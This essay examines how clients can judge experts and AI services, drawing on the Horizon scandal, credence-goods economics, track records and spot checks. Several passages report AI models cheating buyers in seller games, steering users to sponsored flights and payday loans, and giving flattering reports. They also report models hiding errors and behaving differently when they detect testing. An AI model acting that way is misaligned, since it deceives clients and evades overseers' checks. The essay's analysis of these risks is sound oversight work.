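In 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to transfer £8,000 to a smaller branch. The screen froze, and a software fault recorded the transfer again each time she pressed Enter, which left the accounts £24,000 out. She could see that the figure was absurd, but other subpostmasters saw only a total that didn't match and couldn't inspect the software to find out why.

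Alan Bates, who ran a Post Office branch in Wales, reported problems in 2000. He lost his contract in 2003 after refusing to accept liability for the shortfalls, according to The Independent's *The key events leading up to Post Office inquiry report publication* (2025). Lee Castleton also blamed the computer and refused to pay. The Post Office spent more than £300,000 taking him to court and bankrupted him, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained*. Many subpostmasters later testified that helpline staff had told them nobody else was having this trouble.

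From 2000 to 2013, the Post Office prosecuted people in England and Wales based on Horizon's data. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), the Post Office used the data to prove losses that it argued only theft, false accounting or fraud could explain. Other authorities brought the prosecutions in Scotland and Northern Ireland. Courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people, according to the inquiry's figures reported in The Independent.

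Subpostmasters began to find one another after Computer Weekly published seven of their stories in 2009, and eventually 555 of them sued the Post Office together. The lawsuit gave their expert access to Fujitsu's internal records of known errors, which no single defendant had been able to use properly. On 16 December 2019 (ObiterJ, 2025), Mr Justice Fraser found that bugs in Horizon could and did cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely. Southwark Crown Court quashed six convictions a year later, and the Court of Appeal quashed 39 more in April 2021. An Act of Parliament quashed most of the rest in 2024.

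Horizon had some of the protections that cars have. Thousands of branches used the same system, and its users noticed the errors. But the Post Office received the complaints, investigated them, demanded the missing money and, in England and Wales, brought the prosecutions. Anyone who reported a shortfall risked becoming a suspect, and the Post Office treated the complaints as evidence of theft when it should have treated them as evidence against the software.

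### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000 a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Post Office complained that prosecutions might fail because of the rule's technical requirements, according to the Law Gazette. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended abolishing the rule, and since 2000 the courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the defence can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution must prove that it did not, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). A defendant who can't get the error records will struggle to show that a malfunction was possible.

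The presumption that the software works can also lead people to confuse its accuracy across all branches with its accuracy in the cases prosecutors see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that of 10,000 branches, 20 have a thief in a given year and Horizon wrongly reports a shortfall in 10 others. Prosecutors look only at the 30 branches with a reported shortfall, and Horizon is wrong about a third of them. The presumption can still seem reasonable, because Horizon is right about 99.9 per cent of all branches.

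People disagree about how much harm the presumption did. A journalist who had followed the affair for years wrote in Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever cited it in a subpostmaster's case. DIGIT reported that the government blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a different presumption would not have fixed. The old rule might not have saved the subpostmasters either. In a 1993 shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that the tills had been working, and the Post Office could have found someone to vouch for Horizon. The argument for reform seems strongest on access to error logs and the chance to test the system, because these finally decided the matter.

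The reform is unfinished. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence in January 2025. On 10 March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed in the House of Lords to abolish the presumption and make courts satisfy themselves that disputed computer evidence is reliable. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), another peer pointed out that France, Germany and India all demand more proof than England does and that their criminal courts still function, and Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could contest a computer's output without proper access to the system. The minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure, and Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

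In May the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers. According to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026), it also discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked. This is a serious objection, since computers produce evidence in most modern prosecutions. The committee signed a set of amended rules in June, but its *12 June 2026 minutes* do not mention computer evidence, and the presumption remains. In May 2026 the US Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules put off a proposed rule on machine-generated evidence for further study, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026).

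### Which of these protections do AI services have?

The three cases suggest when institutions can stand in for a person's own evaluation. Someone without a stake in the answer has to collect reports of failure, and outsiders have to be able to test the product in ways its maker did not choose. The product must stay the same long enough for test results to remain valid. Someone must be able to find the cause of a fault and compel a repair, and the provider should bear the consequences of the fault, not the person who reports it.

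A popular AI model resembles a car in that many people use the same one, so one user's trouble is evidence about everyone's. But a program that an AI agent writes for one client is more like a car built for a single buyer. The payroll code on the healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied is used nowhere else, so the operator cannot learn about its faults from another practice's bad experience.

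Even the model changes, since providers release new ones every few months and may adjust existing ones in between. Some providers help by letting business customers keep using a version identified by its date for a time. If a provider changes a model but keeps its name, clients can't tell the versions apart, just as repair shops could not tell GM's two switches apart. Goldberg's principle would entitle them to a warning.

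Most complaints about AI services go to the provider, as complaints about Horizon went to the Post Office. New US state laws require large developers to report significant safety incidents to the authorities, and the Illinois law also protects employees who raise concerns (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). A payroll program that underpays one employee is unlikely to count. Volunteers collect reports of AI failures in a public database, but unlike NHTSA, they cannot demand documents or order a recall.

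Many outsiders test public models without the maker's cooperation, much as the West Virginia team tested cars. This is probably the strongest protection that AI services have. But some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use, so they may behave differently when tested, even if nobody designed them to.

Repairing the model is easier than repairing cars. A provider that runs a model on its own computers can replace it for every user within a day, whereas GM had to get millions of owners to visit a dealer. But replacing a faulty model does not fix the programs it has already written, and nobody has a list of those. A programmer can find and correct the bug in one of them, but it is much harder to work out why the model made the mistake and therefore where else it has made it.

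Clients usually bear the cost of errors. In their terms, providers commonly tell users to check the output, and they limit what they will pay if it is wrong. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to extend their product liability laws to software, including AI. Those laws will cover injury to people and damage to private property, but not a business's losses from miscalculated wages.

American law has had no close equivalent of type approval or periodic inspection for general-purpose AI models. Illinois will add something like an inspection under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law in July 2026. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Neither California nor New York requires such audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement applies to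 companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Cooley (2026) describes the audits as a step from self-reported compliance to outside verification.

The auditor will check whether the developer has met its legal duties, including publishing and following a safety framework, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). An outsider with access to internal records might catch a company that describes safety tests it never ran. The subpostmasters had no such outsider until they went to court. But the developer writes the framework and hires the auditor, and a compliance audit is more like checking a car maker's paperwork than measuring its cars' exhaust on the road.

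Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A $1 million penalty is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that must have an audit. GM's fine was also small for a company of its size, and GM paid far more to the people its cars had injured and to the families of those who died.

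The Act is modeled on a California law that mainly addresses catastrophic risks, such as an AI system that helps someone build a weapon. A developer could pass every audit for such risks while its agents wrote faulty payroll programs. The operator of the healthcare platform will have an inspector for her software only if she hires one.

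## How do experts treat customers who cannot judge their work?

A car mechanic usually finds the fault, recommends the repair, carries it out and writes the bill. Even if the car runs well afterwards, an owner who knows nothing about cars can't tell whether a cheaper repair would have worked as well. Economists call such a repair a credence good, meaning a good or service whose seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the category in 1973. Buyers can inspect clothes in the shop and judge wine by drinking it, but they may never find out whether they needed a particular repair.

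Hardwig asked when it is rational to believe an expert. Economists who study credence goods mostly take the expert's knowledge for granted and ask whether he gains by misusing it.

### The leaking cooler

Suppose a car's cooler leaks. Sometimes a new gasket is enough to stop the leak, and sometimes the car needs a new cooler. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, use this case to explain three kinds of abuse:

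- Undertreatment: the mechanic replaces only the gasket when the cooler itself is broken. The leak stops for a few days and then comes back.
- Overtreatment: he replaces the whole cooler when a gasket would have been enough.
- Overcharging: he replaces the gasket and bills the owner for a cooler.

The owner will notice undertreatment if the leak returns soon enough. She can't detect the other two by driving the car, because it runs equally well whether or not she has paid a fair price. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, begin with the common advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot. An old cooler in the boot shows that he replaced it, but she can't know whether he needed to unless she can tell a broken cooler from a sound one.

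### How prices can remove the temptation

Dulleck and Kerschbamer showed that competition between sellers can remove the incentive to cheat if three conditions hold. First, customers must be equally likely to have the serious problem and must value a repair equally. Second, after the diagnosis, the customer must accept the repair and the garage must do it at the advertised price. Third, there must be either liability, meaning the garage cannot get away with an insufficient repair (for example, because the customer pays only if the car works), or verifiability, meaning the customer can see which repair the garage did.

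Liability prevents undertreatment, and verifiability prevents overcharging. Neither directly prevents overtreatment, so prices have to do that.

The first example, on verifiability, uses invented numbers. A gasket job costs the garage 50 euros, including labour, and a new cooler costs it 300. If it charges 100 for the gasket and 500 for the cooler, it makes 50 on a gasket and 200 on a cooler, so it gains 150 by telling an owner with a bad gasket that she needs a cooler. If it charges 100 and 350, it makes 50 either way and has no reason to lie. If it charges 100 and 340, it makes only 40 on a cooler, so it does better by selling everyone a gasket.

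Customers who understand this will prefer the garage with equal mark-ups. Suppose half of all leaks need a new cooler. At the garage that charges 100 and 500, a customer should expect to pay 500 whatever is wrong. At the garage that charges 100 and 350, she can expect an honest diagnosis and an average bill of 225. Competition should therefore push garages towards equal mark-ups.

Now suppose that the customer can't see what the mechanic did but pays only if the leak stops for good. A garage with two prices would always charge her the higher one, so it should instead set a single price for stopping the leak, say 225 euros. It then makes 175 on a gasket job and loses 75 on a cooler, for an average profit of 50. An unnecessary cooler would cost the garage another 250 and bring in no extra money. Both sides have to be committed to this arrangement, because the garage would rather turn away every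 customer whose cooler is broken.

Customers can often take a diagnosis to another garage, but a model in *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?* (Rasch and Waibel, 2015) shows that this gives them limited protection. Suppose garages tell one in five owners who need only a new gasket that they need a new cooler. If half of all leaks really require a cooler, then one in six owners who are told they need one has only a bad gasket. A second garage would tell such an owner the truth four times in five and save her 250 euros. The second opinion is therefore worth 1/6 × 4/5 × 250, or about 33 euros. An owner who values the time and trouble of another visit at more than that is better off staying with the first garage. If all garages were honest, nobody would have a reason to get a second opinion, but then a garage could cheat safely. Some cheating therefore always remains in the model.

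Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested the theory in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2009), a laboratory experiment in which 936 participants played buyers and sellers under 16 combinations of rules. According to the theory, either liability or verifiability should have been enough to make the market work well. Liability did help a lot, but verifiability made little difference. One possible reason is that a buyer under liability only has to compare prices, while under verifiability she has to work out the seller's costs and the incentives they give him. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient. Letting buyers recognise sellers who had treated them badly before also had little effect.

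### What undercover customers found

Researchers can measure cheating in real markets by sending in customers whose needs they already know. For *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services*, Schneider (2012) arranged undercover visits to garages with a test car. Undertreatment and overtreatment were both widespread, and more than half of the repairs the garages carried out were unnecessary. Garages did not do significantly better when the customer posed as someone who might return than when the customer posed as a one-time visitor. This makes sense if customers who can't recognise bad work have no reason to go elsewhere. Garages with more idle capacity at the time of the visit were more likely to recommend a repair.

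In a Swiss experiment, a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 dentists, and 50 of them (27.8 per cent) recommended some. Dentists recommended treatment more often when the patient appeared to have a lower social and economic status. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer count every such recommendation as fraudulent. Some dentists may have believed that the treatment was needed, but this would not explain why they recommended it more often when the patient looked poorer.

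In an experiment in Athens, about 45 per cent of taxi drivers took at least a short detour, and 11 per cent overcharged, for example by inventing surcharges. Drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the city. In a later experiment, passengers who mentioned that their employer would pay were about 13 per cent more likely to be overcharged.

Computer repair shops also charge more when they expect an insurer to pay. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016), in *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers*, found that the average bill rose by more than 80 per cent, from about 70 euros, when the shop heard that an insurer would cover it. Most of the increase came from unnecessary parts and from charges for hours that nobody had worked. In a survey, repair shops explained that insured customers worry less about costs.

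Results from German garages are more reassuring. The country's largest automobile club plants the same five faults in each car, such as a loose exhaust and a low coolant level, and sends the cars to garages for inspection. Rasch and Waibel studied 134 of these visits (124 according to their introduction) and found that only six garages, or 4.5 per cent, had charged for repairs they had not done. Schneider found a similar rate of overcharging, in three of 51 visits, by an average of 32 dollars.

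The German figure is a minimum, because it leaves out garages that billed for a more expensive repair than the one they did. It also excludes unnecessary repairs, so it doesn't contradict Schneider's finding. But it suggests that few garages simply invent work. Half of the six that overcharged had debts larger than their assets, compared with 12 per cent of the others. Five of the six also had relatively few competitors nearby, but six cases are too few to establish a cause.

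The same tests found that missed faults were a more common problem. The garages detected an average of 4.2 of the five faults, missing about 15 per cent, although all five were on the manufacturers' checklists. An owner whose honest mechanic overlooks a loose exhaust may be worse off than one who pays 32 dollars too much.

### Why a little knowledge can hurt a buyer

A customer might try to protect herself by looking up the problem first. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter tested this in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (2023), using 12 laptops whose only fault was that the researchers had pulled the memory modules slightly out of their slots. The laptops beeped and would not start. A website gave two possible causes for the beeps, a problem with the memory or with the main board. Any repair shop that opened the laptop could see the loose modules and push them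 back in.

The researchers emailed 119 shops in five German cities and varied what the customer told them. Assistants who did not know what the emails said then dropped off the laptops.

| What the customer added to the request | Average bill in euros |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.21 |
| A correct guess (memory) | 44.85 |
| A price limit of 50 euros | 47.09 |
| A wrong guess (main board) | 84.50, or 67.10 without one bill of 450 |
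| A price limit of 200 euros | 86.86 |

The first three averages are too close together for the differences to mean much, so a correct guess saved the customer nothing. A wrong guess cost her about 29 euros, even with the extreme bill excluded. Since she couldn't know whether her guess was right, she would have done better not to mention it.

Of the 30 shops the researchers later surveyed, 26 said the wrong guess would probably or certainly not add to the repair time. But a dishonest shop could learn from it which expensive story the customer was ready to believe. Shops claimed unnecessary extra work in 10 of 46 cases after a wrong guess or a high price limit, compared with 5 of 71 in the other groups. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a theoretical model in which sellers also cheat customers most often when they already have some reason to think their problem is serious.

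The experiment tested only what happens when customers reveal their guesses. A customer might still benefit from reading about the beeps if she keeps her guess to herself and then asks why the bill includes a new main board.

Online ratings were more useful. In Berlin the researchers took laptops with the same fault to 58 shops that had at least three reviews. Shops rated above the median charged 43.48 euros on average, and the rest charged 59.52, a difference that was only just statistically significant. This is surprising, because the reviewers could not have known whether their repairs had been necessary. They wrote mostly about things they could judge, such as whether the staff were friendly and the computer worked. Shops that did well on these points apparently also tended to charge fairer prices.

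Ratings help only if they are genuine. Among the reviews that Yelp, a review site, sets apart as less reliable, more positive reviews were associated with higher prices. The Berlin results also don't show that ratings make shops behave better. Ratings may only help customers find the shops that were already more honest, which would fit Schneider's finding that the hope of repeat business did not improve garages' behaviour.

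### What an AI provider gains by cheating

An AI provider cannot inflate the bill of a subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee, just as the garage cannot inflate the bill of a customer who pays 225 euros for any leak. But the fixed price kept the garage honest only because the garage had to stop the leak. AI providers usually accept little liability for errors, and every extra minute of computing costs them money, so the theory predicts that the main danger for subscribers is undertreatment. An AI agent undertreats when it hides an error message without fixing the cause, as a garage does when it replaces only the gasket on a broken cooler.

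Many AI providers charge businesses by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model produces. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, point out that the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. A model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", and the provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer sees the same word and can't prove that she has paid double. Charging by the character would remove the incentive to misreport tokens, because anyone can count characters. The paper shows that overcharging would be possible and profitable, but not that any provider does it.

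Advertising gives providers another reason to serve the client badly. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) notes that a sponsored comparison may favour a product that suits the user less. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Maier, Sopa and colleagues had twelve models act as a travel assistant on a website with sponsors. Each model could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a similar one for $500 to $700. The ten open models, whose weights anyone can download, recommended the expensive flight in 46.9 per cent of trials, and two older OpenAI models did so in 53 per cent. When the user first asked for a neutral table comparing the options, these rates fell to 1 per cent and zero.

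The table works because a traveller can compare two prices herself. It would be much less help in choosing between two designs for a payroll program. In another test, the researchers told the models to promote certain lenders, and a user then described financial distress. The ten open models promoted high-interest payday loans in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. The researchers doubt that comparing prices would protect users in this situation.

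A provider may also gain by pleasing the client. Unlike the garage's three abuses, this gives the client what she seems to want. For example, Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, found that California motorists were 30 per cent more likely to return to an emissions inspection firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Inspectors therefore had a reason to be lenient. Many of these motorists presumably wanted the certificate more than clean exhaust. The operator of the healthcare platform does want working software, but if she can judge only the agent's report, she may reward a favourable one. Since developers train models partly on human approval, a model may learn to give such reports, or to agree when a client wrongly guesses the cause of a fault.

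### Language models as sellers

Two sets of experiments have put language models in the mechanic's role. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) uses a game in which each buyer has either a small or a big problem, with equal chances. The seller knows which. Solving the problem is worth 10 points to the buyer. A cheap treatment costs the seller 2 points and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both.

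Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, often cheated when Erlei had it play the seller without giving it a goal. When he told it to maximise the seller's earnings, it always gave the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one unless the rules prevented this. Human sellers were more honest, although about 30 per cent tried to cheat at least one buyer. Human buyers seemed to expect this difference. Without protective rules, 66 per cent were willing to deal with a human seller and between 44 and 50 per cent with the model. Under liability, 77 or 78 per cent were willing to deal with either.

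One result reveals a weakness in the theory of equal mark-ups, which assumes that a seller who gains nothing by cheating will be honest. When Erlei showed the model data from earlier games between people, it copied their prices of 4 and 8 points. It made a profit of 2 on either treatment, so it had nothing to gain by cheating buyers who could see which treatment they got. The prices attracted more buyers, but the model still cheated those with big problems by giving them the cheap treatment.

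Telling buyers the model's goal helped more. Erlei let human sellers hand their decisions to the model and choose its goal. When buyers couldn't see the goal, and no rules protected them, 53 per cent of sellers chose a model with the goal of profit for its owner. When buyers could see it, 11 per cent did, and the share of sellers choosing a model meant to maximise the total earnings of buyer and seller rose from 20 to 58 per cent. Buyers could rely on this information because the experimenter supplied it. An AI company's customers have to trust its account of what it trained a model to do, and the training may not have had the intended effect.

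*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) repeated the game with GPT-5.1 as both buyer and seller. In single rounds without protective rules, the seller again tried to cheat every buyer, both when it was given no goal and when it was told to maximise its own earnings. Telling it to care about fairness or total earnings removed most of the cheating. These results may be weak evidence of how a model treats a real client. The instructions called the two sides "Player A" and "Player B" and told the model to find a strategy, so it may have treated cheating as a legitimate move in a game.

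The buyers' behaviour matters to anyone considering using an AI agent to choose an expert. Over 16 rounds, GPT-5.1 buyers learned to wait until prices fell and then bought, without considering what the mark-ups gave the seller an incentive to do. Being able to recognise sellers from earlier rounds helped the buyers when sellers had no stated goal, but hurt them when sellers pursued their own profit. In that case, groups of four buyers earned an average of 55 points over the whole game, although they could have earned 102 by never buying anything.

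## How much do track records and spot checks show?

Goldman thought that a track record might be a novice's best evidence about an expert, because a novice can often see that past work turned out well without understanding why. Suppose an AI agent has prepared 300 payslips for a client and all of them were right. It may still make mistakes in future, because an agent that gets one payslip in 1,000 wrong would produce 300 correct ones in a row about three times in four.

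### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that any one payslip is wrong. If each payslip is a separate trial with the same p, the chance of n correct ones in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians ask which values of p would make such a record too surprising to believe, and they usually draw the line at a chance of 5 per cent. The largest value of p that remains believable is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

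Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, after 300 flawless payslips the client can say with 95 per cent confidence that the agent's error rate is no higher than 3/300, or 1 per cent. Someone who always reasons this way will set the upper limit too low at most one time in 20.

With a limit of 1 per cent, there could still be ten wrong payslips in the next 1,000. The client would have to check 3,000 payslips and find no errors to lower the limit to 0.1 per cent. One error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

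The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that future tasks will be like past ones, and that the provider stays the same. All three assumptions can fail in payroll. If the 300 payslips cover 30 paydays for the same ten employees, who work the same hours every month, the agent has done nearly the same ten sums 30 times. That is closer to ten trials than to 300, and ten flawless trials only put an upper limit of about 26 per cent on the error rate. If an employee goes on parental leave, the agent has to do a calculation that is not in the record. And if the provider replaces the model, the record is of an agent the client no longer uses.

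She also has to know that the payslips were right. Three hundred payslips without a complaint are weaker evidence than three hundred known to be right, because an underpaid employee may not notice.

### How far must a driverless car drive?

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

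Suppose driverless cars really are 20 per cent safer than human drivers and their maker wants to prove it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that its fleet would have to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years, to have an 80 per cent chance of succeeding. They concluded that test-driving alone could not establish that driverless cars are safe before they go on sale.

By the end of June 2026, the robotaxis of Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the 275 million that the easiest test requires. The human death rate has hardly changed, since NHTSA (2026) puts it at 1.10 per 100 million miles for 2025. But according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind in September 2025 as the car was turning off the road. The impact threw the rider in front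 of another vehicle, and the rider died in hospital. The Waymo may have done nothing wrong, but the death still counts because the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo says that it has not yet driven enough to compare its death rate with that of human drivers.

Less severe crashes are more common, so a difference in how often they happen shows up sooner. Waymo estimates that its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 instead of 58. That difference is far too large to be luck. It is also a reason to expect fewer deaths, though it doesn't measure the death rate.

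Waymo chose the methods behind these estimates, so an outside check is valuable. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police than human drivers did. They had 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, although the Austin sample was small.

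IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other robotaxi company because the companies must report their crashes but not their mileage. Ten crashes could be an excellent record or a terrible one, depending on the distance driven. Clients have the same problem when an AI provider publishes a list of its model's failures but not the number of tasks the model attempted.

### New software and flooded roads

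Waymo keeps changing its software, so the 271.3 million miles were driven by different versions. The safety engineer Koopman (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every update or change in road conditions may invalidate earlier experience. Waymo pools the miles from all versions because each version alone has too few for a useful comparison. It uses other methods to decide whether each new version is safe enough to release.

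The miles driven on a single software version may be too few to show much about its safety. Suppose a version runs for one week, covers 4 million miles and kills nobody. By the rule of three, its death rate could still be as high as 75 per 100 million miles, nearly 70 times the human rate. Most updates presumably change little, so miles driven on earlier versions still count as evidence, but only an engineer who knows what changed can judge how much.

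In autumn 2025, for example, Waymo's cars were illegally passing school buses that had stopped for children. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* records 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, and a software update that reached all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The Washington Times reported that school officials in Austin had counted 19 incidents, including five after Waymo told the district that an update had solved the problem. The update described in the recall report also improved the cars' behaviour in other ways.

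A good record can also be irrelevant to a task unlike the earlier ones. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 robotaxis after one of them drove into a flooded road (The Next Web, *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road*, 2026). Millions of miles on dry streets had been little evidence of how the cars would handle floods. Waymo's figures also don't show how the cars handle snow, because the cities they cover get hardly any.

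They also leave out freeways. Understanding AI reports that in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of the people in the truck complained of back pain. The Waymo had left the conditions in which it had a good record, and its passengers would have had no way to prevent that.

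### Software that must almost never fail

Some software has to be far more reliable than a driver. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli asked whether anyone could measure the reliability of programs such as those that control an airliner in flight. A typical target is one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to show that a program met this target. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 34 years, but testers would have to start again whenever the program changed.

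Butler and Finelli also looked for ways around the problem. Some statistical models extrapolate from the pace at which testers find and remove bugs, but they found that these models also need an impossible amount of testing.

A more promising idea was to have separate teams write the same program and run all the versions together. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours. Testers could establish this in about two weeks with 1,000 computers. If the failures are independent, both versions will fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours, which is well within the target.

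This depends on whether the failures are independent. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that determines from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification but did not work together. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million randomly generated inputs.

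Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right about 99 per cent of the time. But on 1,255 of the inputs, at least two programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and programmers who had never spoken to each other made mistakes on the same parts.

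Running several versions can still prevent many failures, but multiplying their failure rates does not show how many. Butler and Finelli added that testing cannot settle this either, because confirming that the versions fail together only once in a billion hours would again take hundreds of thousands of years. AI models may also share errors.

A few thousand correct and varied payslips might be enough for a small business to rely on a payroll program, because the owner can repay an underpaid employee. When one failure could kill hundreds of people, as with an airliner's software, no feasible test record is long enough, so the case for relying on the software has to include evidence about how people designed and checked it.

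### What a spot check can find

A client who can't rely on an agent's long track record can check a sample of its work. Suppose an agent has produced 1,000 payslips, 2 per cent of them are wrong, and the client picks 50 at random to check. Each one has a 98 per cent chance of being right, so the chance that all 50 are right is 0.98^50, about 36 per cent, and she has about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one error.

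This assumes that she recognises every error she looks at. If she recognises only half of them, each payslip has a 1 per cent chance of alerting her, and her chance of finding anything falls to 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent. If the errors are of a kind that she never recognises, it is zero. Larger samples help only in the first two cases:

| Share of errors the inspector recognises | 50 inspected | 150 inspected | 300 inspected |
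|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64% | 95% | More than 99% |
| Half | 39% | 78% | 95% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The calculation treats the batch as very large. For a batch of exactly 1,000, the percentages in the first two rows are up to about one point higher.)

A spot check that finds no errors can still miss many. If the client checks 50 payslips and finds nothing wrong, the upper limit on the error rate is 6 per cent by the rule of three, so as many as 60 of the 1,000 could be wrong. If she recognises only half the errors, the limit rises to 12 per cent.

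The last row of the table matters most to people who cannot evaluate the work. Suppose the law entitles employees to extra pay for night shifts and neither the agent nor the client knows this. The client could read all 1,000 payslips and approve every one. A payroll accountant who read 50 would have a 64 per cent chance of catching the mistake. She would do better to pay the accountant for an afternoon than to spend a week checking the payslips herself.

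She could estimate what share of errors she catches by asking somebody to hide 20 mistakes in the payslips. If she finds ten, she catches about half of the errors of that kind. But that person can only hide mistakes they think of, so the test won't reveal kinds of error that both of them overlook.

The sample should also be random and unpredictable to the provider. Volkswagen's cars did well on a test whose conditions the company knew in advance. A client can also choose some unusual cases, such as an employee who left mid-month, but she should count these separately because they show more about rare situations than about the overall error rate.

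### Scoring a forecaster

Forecasts are unusually easy for a lay client to check, because the outcome eventually becomes known. Someone who knows nothing about the car industry can collect forecasts of how many cars Tesla will deliver next quarter and later compare them with the actual number.

The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event an 80 per cent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers "50 per cent" scores 0.25.

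A forecaster's score means little on its own. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions were about whether the sun would rise. Scores can be compared when several forecasters answer the same questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 the model GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 on one benchmark, while superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records, had 0.081 (lower is better). In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the difference had probably disappeared.

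The forecasting website Metaculus similarly compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a statistical tie on questions from May to August 2026, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question on Metaculus's own scale. The gap was about as small in the spring, but a year earlier it was 20 points.

In spring 2026, Metaculus's best bot came 33rd out of 1,130 in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that AI systems from other developers had taken the first two places by September. A client who relied on a record from 2025 would have badly underestimated the AI forecasters of 2026. After a change of provider, an old record can therefore understate ability as well as overstate it.

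Picking the forecaster with the best record introduces another error, because that record may be partly luck. If 1,000 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses, at least one will probably get all ten right. In the spring comparison, Metaculus chose its ten bots from 173 by their final ranking, which may have made them look slightly better than they were, since some had probably been lucky. Scoring the winner again on new questions corrects for this.

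The questions in these contests also have answers within months. A good record on quarterly car sales is only weak evidence that a forecast for 2040 will be accurate, and a client will have acted on that forecast long before she can score it.

### Deciding which answers need no review

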